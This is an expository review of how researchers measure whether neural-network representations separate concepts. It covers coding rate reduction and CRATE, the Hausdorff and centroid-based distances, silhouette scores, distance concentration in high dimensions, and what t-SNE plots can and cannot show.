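The classes in opposite directions get a score of zero even though they are as far apart as possible. The formula doesn't subtract each class's mean, and a point makes the same contribution to $Z^\top Z$ as its mirror image. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the reduction is zero at every precision whenever one class's representations mirror the other's through the origin.

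In the running example, the true coding rate reduction is exactly zero, although a linear classifier is right 99.87% of the time. Adding 3 to the first coordinate of every point raises the reduction to 0.57 nats (at an error of 0.1 per coordinate) without making the classes any easier or harder to separate. A low coding rate reduction is therefore not evidence that a concept is missing.

### What the maximum guarantees

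Yu and colleagues studied representations that maximize the reduction when each class $k$ may occupy at most $d_k$ dimensions. They proved that if the space has enough dimensions for all the classes, the classes lie in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so every vector in one class is at right angles to every vector in the others. If also $\varepsilon^4 < \min_k \frac{n_k}{n}\frac{d^2}{d_k^2}$, each class uses all of its $d_k$ dimensions and spreads equally along them, except possibly along one. For ten equally sized classes of 12 dimensions each in a 128-dimensional space, this requires $\varepsilon$ to be below about 1.8.

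The second property distinguishes this objective from cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, which rewards only correct predictions. Yu and colleagues found that representations trained with cross-entropy varied much less within each class than those trained with coding rate reduction. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after corrupting some of the labels. The two objectives gave nearly equal accuracy with a tenth of the labels corrupted, but with half corrupted, coding rate reduction reached 84.3% and cross-entropy 60.4%. They leave the reason for this robustness as an open question.

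Training may not reach a global maximum, so Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Global Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction*, studied a version of the objective that penalizes large representations instead of fixing their scale. They proved that the classes are also orthogonal at every local maximum, and that every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle that gradient ascent from a random start almost surely escapes. The guarantee about variation is weaker, because only a global maximum ensures that the representation uses as many dimensions as possible. At a local maximum, all of a class's points may lie at the origin, which leaves the class with no dimensions.

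*A Local Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction via Error Bounds* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) added that, near a local maximum, the distance to the nearest local maximum is at most a constant times the size of the gradient. Gradient ascent therefore closes at least a fixed proportion of the remaining gap at each step. Both analyses treat the representations as free variables, but a real network can change them only through its weights. Wang, Liu and colleagues note that their bound carries over to that case only under additional assumptions.

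These results concern the classes the researcher labeled, on the training inputs. They don't identify which property of an input places it in its class's subspace. They also don't link concepts to individual activations, since rotating the whole space leaves the coding rate reduction unchanged.

### Networks derived from the coding rate

Coding rate reduction became associated with interpretability mainly through network design. Engineers choose the layers of most networks by trial and error, but Chan and colleagues derived the layers of ReduNet in 2022 by writing out gradient ascent on the coding rate reduction and making each step a layer. Each layer therefore has a mathematical purpose, which is to move the representations toward a higher coding rate reduction.

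*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) applies the idea to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and calls the resulting network, CRATE, "white-box (fully mathematically interpretable)". A transformer alternates between attention, which mixes information across tokens, and a block that processes each token separately. CRATE's objective is

$$R(Z) - R^c(Z;U) - \lambda \lVert Z\rVert_0$$

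$R^c$ is the total coding rate of the tokens after projection onto several learned subspaces $U$, which replace labeled classes. $\lVert Z\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This term favors sparse representations and, unlike the coding rate, depends on the choice of axes. In the derivation, attention is a gradient step that lowers $R^c$, and the second block is a step that makes the representation sparser.

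The attention step only approximates the exact gradient, which requires inverting a matrix for every subspace. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction: Compression Is All There Is?* (2023), a longer account of CRATE, describes this as computationally intensive. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found that the approximation reverses the intended effect. It starts from $\log x \approx (x-1) - \frac{1}{2}(x-1)^2$ for each eigenvalue $x$ inside the determinant, then drops the $(x-1)$ term. Lowering the remaining term, $-\frac{1}{2}(x-1)^2$, makes the eigenvalues larger. When Hu and colleagues passed random data through 12 such attention steps, every step raised the coding rate instead of lowering it.

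In complete CRATE models with random initial weights, the full objective improved over roughly the first nine of the 12 layers and then got worse. Hu and colleagues suspect that the second block makes up for the attention step. Training then made the objective worse at almost every layer, while the models learned to classify images. On CIFAR-10, the model with the attention step as derived reached 76.9% accuracy, and a variant with the step's sign corrected reached 81.5%. The standard CRATE, which departs from the derivation by replacing one of the derived matrices with freely learned weights, was the most accurate of the three at 86.7%.

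A layer that followed its derivation exactly might still have activations that nobody could interpret. Lowering the coding rate is an operation on vectors, and a step can do this whether a direction represents legal vocabulary or a mixture of topics that nobody could name.

*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (Bai and Ma, 2024) reports the most direct test so far of whether CRATE's activations are understandable, although it used language models instead of people. Bai and Ma trained CRATE and GPT-2 models of matching depth on the same text. For each neuron (a single activation in the block after attention), one language model read passages along with the neuron's activity and wrote an explanation. A second model used only the explanation to predict the activity on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, scaled so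 that 100 is perfect. The test has three versions, which differ in the length and choice of passages.

| Layers | Strongest and random passages (CRATE / GPT-2) | Random passages only (CRATE / GPT-2) | Short passages (CRATE / GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

CRATE scored lower than GPT-2 with one layer and higher with two or more, but at 12 layers its lead was substantial only on random passages. All the scores were low. CRATE also predicted text less well than GPT-2, but this probably doesn't explain its lead, because a half-trained CRATE had a higher loss than the finished one and its neurons were less interpretable.

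The experiment can't isolate the contribution of the coding rate, since CRATE also has built-in sparse coding and fewer parameters. Sparsity is a plausible cause of the difference in scores between the two architectures. When Bai and Ma trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2's activations, the score on short passages rose by 38 points, far more than that difference. But on longer passages, CRATE without an autoencoder did better than GPT-2 with one.

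### A background cue with a nearly perfect score

The theorems about the maximum do not determine which property of the input a network uses to separate the classes. Zhou and colleagues examined this with a model small enough to solve exactly. Each input has two binary features. The first, like the shape of a bird in a photograph, always equals the label. The second, like the photograph's background, disagrees with the label with probability $\delta$. One encoder (the part of a network that produces representations) uses only the first feature and maps its two values to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A second encoder does the same with the second feature.

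The encoder that uses the reliable feature reaches the highest possible coding rate reduction. With $a = d/\varepsilon^2$ and $d = 2$, this is $\log(1 + a/2) - \frac{1}{2}\log(1+a)$, or 0.511 nats for $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The encoder that uses the cue falls short by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\Big(1+\frac{a^2}{1+a}\,\delta(1-\delta)\Big)$$

If the cue is wrong 1% of the time, the shortfall is 0.034 nats. This encoder corresponds to the third row of the first table, and its best classifier is wrong 1% of the time. Now suppose the cue reverses and is wrong 99% of the time. The product $\delta(1-\delta)$ is the same for $\delta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.99$, so the coding rate reduction stays at 0.477 nats, but the classifier trained before the reversal is now wrong 99% of the time.

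Zhou and colleagues prove that for any fixed precision, the shortfall can be arbitrarily close to zero while the error after reversal is arbitrarily close to 100%. This holds even if every combination of features in the test also occurs in training. Training in several environments where the cue is wrong at different rates doesn't rule out the failure, and neither does requiring the same linear transformation of the representation to be optimal in all of them.

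The theorem has limits, most of which Zhou and colleagues point out. The reliable encoder always scores slightly higher, and in this model an encoder that reaches the exact maximum can't fail if all four combinations of features occur in training. The theorem doesn't show that gradient ascent would reach the bad encoder. A smaller shortfall also requires a more extreme reversal. With $\delta = 0.01$, the misleading inputs become 99 times as common. Whether the shortfall is small also depends on the precision. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it is 7% of the maximum, but at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the shortfall for the same cue is 2.65 of 4.26 nats, or 62%.

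The concept also remains decodable after the reversal, because a new classifier trained on the reversed data would again have an error rate of only 1% by assigning the opposite labels. Coding rate reduction correctly measures the two classes as still separate, but it can't detect that they have swapped places or that the separation comes from the background.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to maximize coding rate reduction on Waterbirds, a set of images that combine land birds and water birds with land and water backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. The researchers then fitted a linear probe to the encoder's representations of these images. On test images with mismatched backgrounds, the probe classified 46.84% of the birds correctly. It was correct for 57.07% of the land birds over water, but only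 10.90% of the water birds over land.

This is a clear failure, but the experiment can't establish that the objective caused it. Zhou and colleagues didn't train the same network with cross-entropy, and they acknowledge that many learning methods have trouble telling stable cues from unstable ones. They give no accuracy for matching backgrounds, so we don't know how well the encoder learned the task. They also computed the objective on batches of 128 images with 128 activations per image, whereas Yu and colleagues used batches of 1,000 images with the same number of activations per image. Finally, the probe learned from images in which the background nearly always matched the bird, so it may have relied on the background even if the representation also encoded the bird. A probe trained on equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background would have tested this.

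### Coding rate reduction as a measurement

When researchers train a network to maximize coding rate reduction, a high value mainly confirms that the training worked. The theorems then describe the geometry to expect, at least near the maximum. A network trained in another way need not be near the maximum, and an intermediate value is compatible with many geometries. In the first table, coding rate reduction is 0.477 nats both for two classes that never overlap and for two that overlap in 1% of cases.

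A larger problem is that small samples inflate the coding rate reduction. For 200 points from the running example, 100 from each class, standard results on random matrices give about 268 nats (again with an error of 0.1 per coordinate), although the true value is zero. With 10,000 points, the estimate is still about 27 nats. Shuffling the labels would give the same values on average, so they reflect only chance. In 1,000 dimensions, a few hundred random points are nearly at right angles to one another, so any two groups of them lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, which the objective rewards.

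Ma and colleagues' 2006 method guards against this by also counting the storage needed for each group's principal directions, which raises the total length from $nR$ to $(n+d)R$. With this storage included, splitting the 200 points into two groups increases the total length by about 3%, so the method would keep them together. Coding rate reduction leaves this storage out, which is reasonable when there are many more points than dimensions. Yu and colleagues note that the fuller formula is necessary for clustering finite samples.

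*Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the reduction purely as a measurement. Its score, TransRate, is meant to predict which trained network, or which layer of it, will work best as the starting point for a new task. Huang and colleagues pass labeled examples of the new task through the network and compute the coding rate reduction, without any further training. They tested the score on 32 networks and 16 tasks and report that it predicts performance after transfer well. This test is more relevant than a correlation with the network's original accuracy, because the network may never have seen the new task's labels.

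Huang and colleagues justify TransRate as an estimate of mutual information, which is the amount of information a representation contains about the label. For two equally common classes, mutual information can't exceed 0.69 nats. In the running example it is close to that limit, but the true coding rate reduction is zero and the estimate from 200 points is 268. TransRate could still rank networks correctly if its errors are similar for all of them, but this is less likely when the networks have different numbers of activations. Huang and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds on performance, but these offer limited reassurance because they differ by the entire entropy of the representation, which is about 2,309 nats in the running example.

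Hu and colleagues also used CRATE's objective as a measurement. They trained 64 models from the CRATE family to the same low training loss, then compared each model's objective, averaged across layers, with its generalization gap (validation loss minus training loss). Among models with 384 activations per token, those with better objective values tended to have smaller gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.445. This was the strongest correlation among the 23 measures they compared, just ahead of 0.415 for a measure based on the classifier's margin. Adding the objective to the training loss raised the standard CRATE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 86.67% to 86.79%. The measure can't be applied directly to ordinary transformers because their attention layers use several independent matrices, where CRATE has a single set of subspaces.

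## Hausdorff distance and other distances between groups

Coding rate reduction compares the volumes that labeled groups fill. Many researchers instead measure how far apart the groups are, which is simpler. The distance depends on whether the formula uses the groups' centers, their outermost points or an average over all pairs of points, and these formulas can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data.

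### The Hausdorff distance

The Hausdorff distance between groups $X$ and $Y$, which is the largest nearest-neighbor distance from either group to the other, has the formula

$$d_H(X,Y)=\max\Big\{\max_{x\in X}\min_{y\in Y} d(x,y),\ \max_{y\in Y}\min_{x\in X} d(x,y)\Big\}$$

Suppose $X$ has points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and $Y$ has points at 1 and 3. The distances to the nearest point in the other group are 1, 0 and 1 for the points of $X$, and 0 and 1 for the points of $Y$, so the Hausdorff distance is 1. If the point at 3 moves to 50, its nearest point in $X$ is still the one at 2, and the Hausdorff distance becomes 48, even though the other four points are all still within one unit of the opposite group.

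If the Hausdorff distance between two sets is small, every point of either set is close to a point of the other, so the sets cover nearly the same region. This is useful in medical imaging, where researchers compare the outline a program drew with the correct one, and a single misplaced stretch can matter even if the rest is right.

The guarantee has little to do with whether a classifier can tell the groups apart. The distance can be large while the groups mostly overlap, as in the five-point example, and it can be tiny when they are perfectly separate. For instance, if one group is a row of points along a line and the other is the same row shifted sideways by 0.1, the Hausdorff distance is at most 0.1, but a flat boundary between the rows separates them without error.

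A common variant, the average Hausdorff distance, takes the mean of the nearest-neighbor distances in each group and adds the two means. Moving the fifth point raises this sum from 1.2 to 24.7. The jump is still large because the outlier makes up half of its group. In a group of 100, the same outlier would add only about half a unit. Ribera, Güera and colleagues (2018), in *Locating Objects Without Bounding Boxes*, adapted the averaged version to train networks that mark heads, pupils and plants in images. They note that the averaged version no longer obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from $X$ to $Z$ can exceed the distance from $X$ to $Y$ plus the distance from $Y$ to $Z$. The Chamfer distance also averages over nearest neighbors, and some versions square the distances.

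### A use that fits the definition

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, used the Hausdorff distance for a question about coverage. They wanted disentangled representations, in which each coordinate corresponds to one factor of the data, such as an object's shape or color. Earlier methods pushed the coordinates to be statistically independent, which causes problems when the factors are correlated, as when cows usually appear on grass and camels on sand. Roth and colleagues required only that every combination of coordinate values be possible, so the representation allows for a cow on sand even if that combination is rare.

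To measure how far a cloud falls short of this, they take the values that occur on each of two coordinates, form every combination of them, and compute the Hausdorff distance between these combinations and the actual representations. If the cloud contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), the missing combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0) each lie one unit from the nearest actual point, so the distance is 1. Adding just one example of each missing combination lowers the distance to 0. This sensitivity to single points makes the Hausdorff distance a poor measure of overlap, but it is an advantage here.

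Roth and colleagues sum the distances over all pairs of coordinates, because no realistic data set could cover every combination of all the coordinates. A network could make this sum zero by mapping every input to the same point, so they also train it to reconstruct its input.

They tested the method on synthetic images with known factors and scored how closely single coordinates matched single factors, from 0 to 100. On Shapes3D, a set of images of simple objects, adding the Hausdorff term to a standard method raised the median score from 70.7 to 91.2 when the factors were independent in training, and from 38.0 to 63.5 when one factor was correlated with all the others. The distance measured on training data also correlated with established disentanglement scores on test data, though less strongly when the training factors were more correlated. These results support the Hausdorff distance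 as a measure of missing combinations, but they provide no evidence about how well it measures separation between two labeled classes.

### Centers, ratios and silhouettes

The centroid distance is the distance between two class averages. In the running example, it is 6. It does not depend on how widely each class spreads, so most researchers scale it or use a measure that takes spread into account.

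The separability ratio is the average distance between points of different classes divided by the average distance between points of the same class. A ratio of 1 means no separation on average. The silhouette score makes a similar comparison for each point. If $a$ is the point's average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group, the score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

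The average over all points lies between −1 and 1, and values near 0 suggest overlap.

*The Concept Allocation Zone* divides the distance between centroids by the square root of the total variance within the classes. *Cross-Fusion Distance* (Zhang, Zhang and Song, 2026) introduces a measure of the same name as an improvement on existing ones. This measure is the negative logarithm of the share of total variance that lies within the groups, so it is zero when the two centroids coincide.

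The Mahalanobis distance is

$$\sqrt{(\mu_A-\mu_B)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mu_A-\mu_B)}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the class means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the classes. It compares the gap between the means with the noise that actually obscures that gap, and noise in unrelated directions does not affect it. For two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance, it determines the accuracy of the best classifier, which is $\Phi(\Delta/2)$, where $\Delta$ is the Mahalanobis distance and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. In the running example, $\Phi(3)$ is 99.87%.

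The table gives exact values, without sampling error, for the running example and two altered versions, one with both class means at zero and one with 990 of the 999 noise coordinates removed.

| Measure | Running example | Concept removed | Only 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best classifier | 99.87% | 50% | 99.87% |
| Centroid distance | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Separability ratio | 1.009 | 1 | 1.7 |
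| Silhouette score | 0.009 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Centroid distance over total spread | 0.19 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Cross-Fusion Distance | 0.009 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Deleting the noise coordinates doesn't change the best classifier's accuracy, but it raises the separability ratio from near zero to a value that indicates clear separation. The silhouette score, the scaled centroid distance and Cross-Fusion Distance change in the same way, because all four depend mainly on the squared centroid distance divided by the total variance within the classes. Every noisy coordinate adds to that total, including those a classifier would ignore.

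The Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem but is hard to estimate. With 200 points in 1,000 dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. With 1,000 points per class, the inverse exists, but the estimated distance in the running example is typically about 8.7 instead of 6. A distance of 8.7 would mean that the best classifier makes about one error in 150,000, when it actually makes one in 740. *The Concept Allocation Zone* gives the instability of the inverse as its reason for using total variance instead. The centroid distance is also overestimated in small samples. With 100 points per class, the estimate is about 7.5, and it is about 4.5 when the classes are identical.

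The silhouette score can also mislead when groups come from labels, because statisticians developed it to choose the number of clusters when an algorithm has grouped unlabeled data. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, examined this problem in single-cell biology, where researchers combine measurements from several laboratories and want cells of one type to lie together whichever laboratory they came from. Labeled groups can have irregular shapes that no clustering algorithm would produce, but the score favors compact, round groups. In simulations, very different arrangements received identical scores. On an atlas of human breast cells, a silhouette-based score for the removal of laboratory effects ranked the embeddings in reverse order of quality. In other data, the score for separation of cell types was almost the same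 before any correction for laboratory effects and after a poor one. Running a clustering algorithm and checking how well its clusters matched the labels gave the expected rankings.

### Concentration of distances

In the running example, each of the 999 noise coordinates adds 2, on average, to the squared distance between two points. The first coordinate adds an average of 2 for points in the same class and 38 for points in different classes. Typical distances are therefore $\sqrt{2000}\approx 44.7$ within classes and $\sqrt{2036}\approx 45.1$ between classes. Individual distances vary by about 1, so the two ranges overlap almost completely.

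In high dimensions, random differences in many coordinates average out, so most pairs of points are nearly the same distance apart. This is called concentration of distances. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, illustrate it with 10,000 distances between Gaussian points in 300 dimensions. None was below 20, and most were around 25. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds the same pattern for uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data after standardization. It finds that angles concentrate too, so switching from Euclidean to cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) does not avoid the problem.

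Concentration makes the Hausdorff distance nearly useless in the running example. With 100 points per class, a typical point is about 43 units from its nearest neighbor in the other class, and the largest such distance is roughly 44. If both class means are at zero, the largest distance is still roughly 44. Each Gaussian class covers the whole space, so the Hausdorff distance between the regions they cover is zero. No feasible sample would give a value near zero.

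It is tempting to conclude that distances in high dimensions carry no information. Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse Revisited*, show that this does not follow. They treat each observed point as a true position plus noise, and derive the probability that the closer of two true neighbors still looks closer once noise is added. For the running example, their formula gives the probability that a point is nearer to a random member of its own class than to a random member of the other class:

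$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{12d+8\Delta^2}}\right)=\Phi\left(\frac{36}{\sqrt{12{,}288}}\right)\approx 63\%$$

Here $\Delta$ is the centroid distance and $d$ is the number of dimensions. As dimensions are added, neighbors become reliable if $\Delta^2$ grows faster than $\sqrt{d}$ and random if it grows more slowly. If the class means differed by 0.6 on each of the 1,000 coordinates, $\Delta^2$ would be 360 and the probability would be 99.8%. The separability ratio would be only 1.09, so the distances would look concentrated even though comparing them would almost always identify the right class.

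Combining many distances makes even the original running example easy to classify. Suppose we compute a new point's average squared distance to 100 points of each class and assign it to the class with the smaller average. This is right about 98.6% of the time. The new point's own length contributes equally to all 200 squared distances, so it cancels in the comparison, and averaging removes much of the remaining noise. A separability ratio of 1.009 therefore describes individual distances and puts no useful limit on how accurate a classifier can be when it uses many of them.

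Concentration also produces hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbors of very many others. A point slightly closer than average to the center of the cloud becomes a neighbor of many points without being similar to any of them. Nielsen and colleagues generally found such hubs when they compared internal representations of five language models, although, to their surprise, the distances did not concentrate in every case. They point out that researchers choose to compare representations by Euclidean distance, whereas the model predicts the next word by taking the dot product of its representation of the context with a stored vector for each token. They prove that the resulting probabilities do not concentrate unless the model assigns nearly equal probabilities to all tokens.

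### A controlled comparison of distances

Zhang and colleagues used synthetic data to compare Cross-Fusion Distance with the Hausdorff, Chamfer and Wasserstein distances and maximum mean discrepancy, changing one property of the data at a time. The Wasserstein distance is the least movement needed to shift one group's points onto the other's. Maximum mean discrepancy is a kernel distance that compares similarities within and between groups, where similarity decreases with distance. Each group had 300 or 1,000 points in 32 or 128 dimensions, and each result is an average over 50 random draws.

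| Change to the data | Hausdorff, Chamfer, Wasserstein | Kernel distance | Cross-Fusion Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group moves away | Rise steadily | Rises weakly | Rises most steeply |
| Both groups spread out, centers fixed | Almost constant | Falls gradually | Falls sharply |
| One group splits into clusters, centers coincide | Change noticeably | Changes noticeably | Almost constant |
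| Up to 5% of points become outliers | Rise sharply | Almost constant | Almost constant |

The second row shows a serious weakness of the three distances in the first column, which barely change when groups spread into each other. The third row is debatable evidence for Cross-Fusion Distance, although Zhang and colleagues count it in their measure's favor because they regard a change of shape as irrelevant to overlap. In that experiment, one group stayed in a single cluster at the center while the other split into as many as eight clusters arranged symmetrically around it. If those clusters are far enough out, the groups no longer overlap and a nonlinear classifier can separate them perfectly, but Cross-Fusion Distance remains zero because the groups' centers coincide.

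Cross-Fusion Distance did well in one test on real data. Zhang and colleagues took tissue images from two hospitals, represented them with a network trained on pathology slides, and split each hospital's images at random into two halves, which should differ only by chance. The Hausdorff distance between halves was 40.9 for one hospital and 43.4 for the other, almost as high as the 44.4 between the two hospitals. Cross-Fusion Distance was about 0.0003 between halves and 0.13 between hospitals. In the running example, the Hausdorff distance is also about the same whether or not the groups differ.

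Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the measures predict how much a model's performance drops on images from a different scanner. Their measure, Cross-Fusion Distance, had a correlation of 0.89 with this drop, compared with 0.81 for the kernel distance, 0.74 for Wasserstein, 0.70 for Hausdorff and 0.61 for Chamfer. But each correlation comes from only four data points, one for each way of preprocessing the images. Unrelated quantities would show a correlation of at least 0.89 in either direction about 11% of the time with that few points. Cross-Fusion Distance also swaps the two middle preprocessing methods in Zhang and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it preserves the correct order. The Hausdorff distance is the only one of the five that ranks all four methods correctly, but with so few points this may be luck.

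Even a high correlation across four sets of images would not make Cross-Fusion Distance a test of decodability. In the running example, the distance is only 0.009, close to its minimum, although a linear classifier can decode the concept almost without error.

### Does hate speech lack a representation?

Ponde and colleagues compared categories of text by their separability ratio, using cosine distance and 100 sentences per category. The ratio for computer science against Shakespeare was 1.41 in GPT-OSS-20B and 1.49 in BERT. For hateful against other tweets, it was 1.012 in both models. They concluded that the separation of the class averages "collapses entirely" for hate speech, and suggested that a classifier may have to learn a boundary that the representations do not already encode.

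They did not train a probe, which would have tested this directly. A cosine ratio of 1.012 is compatible with both an almost perfectly decodable concept and a barely decodable one. In the running example, moving the class means from ±3 to ±2.45 lowers the ratio from 1.018 to 1.012, and the best classifier is still right 99.3% of the time. In ten dimensions with the same noise, a ratio of 1.012 would correspond to a best accuracy of only about 60%.

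The ratio alone also can't be used to tell whether the difference is larger than expected by chance. Ponde and colleagues reported their label-shuffling test for the difference in covariance but not for the ratio. In the running example with 100 points per class, shuffled labels would nearly always give a cosine ratio within about 0.001 of 1, so the real value of 1.018 would clearly stand out. Chance variation is larger when a few directions hold most of the variance, as they do in many language models, so 1.012 may or may not be distinguishable from 1. The ratio also depends on small details of the calculation. In a group of 100, counting each sentence's zero distance to itself as a within-class distance raises the ratio by about 1%, most of the reported 1.2% excess.

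Other evidence from Ponde and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Hateful and other tweets overlap in a plot of the three principal directions with the most variance. A similar plot of 200 points from the running example would show its classes mostly apart, so the overlap makes it less likely that hate speech has a direction with such a large variance. It could still have a direction with less variance, which the plot would omit. Ponde and colleagues also compared the distribution of each activation separately, and hateful and other tweets differed less than any other pair among their six categories. That comparison ignores combinations of activations, which a linear probe can use. Adding an instruction to classify the text as hate speech or not didn't restore the separation.

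Ponde and colleagues took all the tweets from one collection about the 2020 US presidential election so that style and subject would not account for any difference, but they did not control the comparisons between topics in this way. The computer science sentences are mostly textbook definitions, while the Shakespeare sentences are lines such as "Brevity is the soul of wit", so a ratio of 1.4 for that pair reflects differences in vocabulary, period and style as well as topic. The ratio also does not always match how close people would judge the topics to be. In BERT, information security and the theory of computation, two branches of computer science, had a higher ratio (1.505) than computer science and Shakespeare (1.487).

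The ratio supports only the narrower finding that, in this sample, a hateful tweet and another tweet are on average about 1% farther apart than two tweets of the same kind. Ponde and colleagues write that a lack of separation "does not imply that classification is impossible" and call their results indicative. Testing a linear probe on held-out tweets from this collection would show how well a linear classifier can distinguish the two groups using the final layer.

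*The Concept Allocation Zone* is more explicit about the limits of its measure, the distance between centroids divided by the total spread. The paper states that two layers with equal values can differ in how well the best classifier would do, because the denominator includes spread in every direction. In the running example, lowering the variance of the 999 noise coordinates from 1 to 0.1 would raise the value from 0.19 to 0.60 without improving the best classifier. In GPT-2-XL, one of the 35 language models the paper covers, the value for the credibility of a text peaks at 1.17 in layer 45 of 48, about six times the running example's original 0.19. A layer may show a peak because it has discarded unrelated variation, and not because the concept has become easier to decode.

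## What a t-SNE plot can and cannot show

Like the separability ratio and the silhouette score, t-SNE starts from the distances between individual points, but it produces a picture instead of a number. Researchers look for separate patches of color in this picture. The meaning of those patches depends on which properties of the original distances t-SNE preserves.

### How the algorithm works

For each point $x_i$, t-SNE gives every other point $x_j$ a weight that falls with distance along a Gaussian curve, scaled so that the weights add up to 1:

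$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The user sets a number called the perplexity, and the algorithm adjusts each width until the exponential of the entropy of that point's weights equals this number. Effective rank uses the same formula to count directions, and here it counts neighbors. A perplexity of 30, a common default, gives every point about 30 effective neighbors, however crowded or empty its surroundings. (The perplexity of a language model is a different quantity.)

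The algorithm then computes one affinity for each pair of points, $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of points. For dots at positions $y_i$ and $y_j$ in the plot, the affinity follows a different curve:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This curve comes from Student's t-distribution, the "t" in t-SNE, and has a heavier tail than a Gaussian. The numerator falls to 0.01 when two dots are about 10 units apart, whereas the Gaussian $\exp(-\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)$ falls to 0.01 at about 2.1 units. Moderately dissimilar points therefore end up far apart, which creates much of the white space between clusters.

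Finally, the algorithm moves the dots to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the affinities in the plot match the original ones:

$$\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Each step pulls points with high affinity together and pushes all pairs apart. The dots start either at random positions near the origin or at positions taken from the first two principal components. For the first 250 steps or so, most implementations multiply every $p_{ij}$ by a factor such as 12. This "early exaggeration" pulls neighbors into tight clumps that can still move past one another.

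### Distances, sizes and densities

The plot does not preserve distances between clusters, because the original affinities hardly depend on them. If two clusters are $10\sigma$ apart, the numerator of the weight is $e^{-50}$, and at $20\sigma$ it is $e^{-200}$. Both are practically zero, so no term in the divergence would make the plotted distance twice as large in the second case. Repulsion and the starting positions mostly determine how the clusters are arranged. In tests on a single-cell dataset, *Optimal Transport Meets t-SNE* (2026) found that the main clusters stayed recognizable across random starts, but their relative positions changed. In a plot of 1.3 million mouse brain cells, *scBubbletree* found that any given distance in the plot corresponded to a wide range of original distances.

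t-SNE loses the size and density of a cluster because it gives each point its own width. If one cluster is a copy of another, enlarged tenfold and far away, its widths are also ten times larger. The affinities within the two clusters are then identical, and nothing in them would make t-SNE draw the clusters at different sizes. A small, dense patch in a plot is therefore not evidence that a network represents a concept more compactly than others.

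### When real clusters appear

The main theoretical result in t-SNE's favor is that sufficiently well-separated clusters appear in the plot. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved this for the early exaggeration phase in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*. They assume that every pair of points in a cluster has at least a tenth of the affinity it would have if each point's affinity were spread evenly over its cluster. With suitable settings, each cluster then shrinks exponentially fast to a small ball, whose size depends on how much affinity its points share with other clusters. Two clusters could shrink to the same place, but this is extremely unlikely from a random start.

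Arora, Hu and Kothari proved a related result for round clusters in 2018. *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) restates its conditions. Each cluster has a typical squared distance $b$, and each point must have more than half of its cluster within that distance. No two points in a cluster may be much closer together than this, where $\gamma$ sets the tolerance. The squared distance between points in different clusters must be at least $(1+\gamma\log n)$ times the larger $b$. For 200 points from the running example, the conditions would require squared distances between the classes of more than 4,000, but the average is 2,036. The result therefore does not cover the example, although a linear classifier makes almost no errors on it.

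Most real data also fail these conditions. Yang and colleagues checked Linderman and Steinerberger's condition on two standard image collections and found that 23% and 48% of the pairs within clusters violated it. The handwritten digits that Linderman and Steinerberger used as an example violated it too, even though t-SNE separates those digits fairly well. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so t-SNE can succeed when they fail, but the theorems seldom guarantee that a particular plot is right.

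### Very different data, the same plot

Researchers usually need the converse, that clusters in the plot imply clusters in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that the strength of clustering in the data can't be inferred from the plot. One of its examples has 100 points in 100 dimensions. The plot shows two distant clumps with a silhouette score of 0.918, but the same two groups score 0.006 in the original space.

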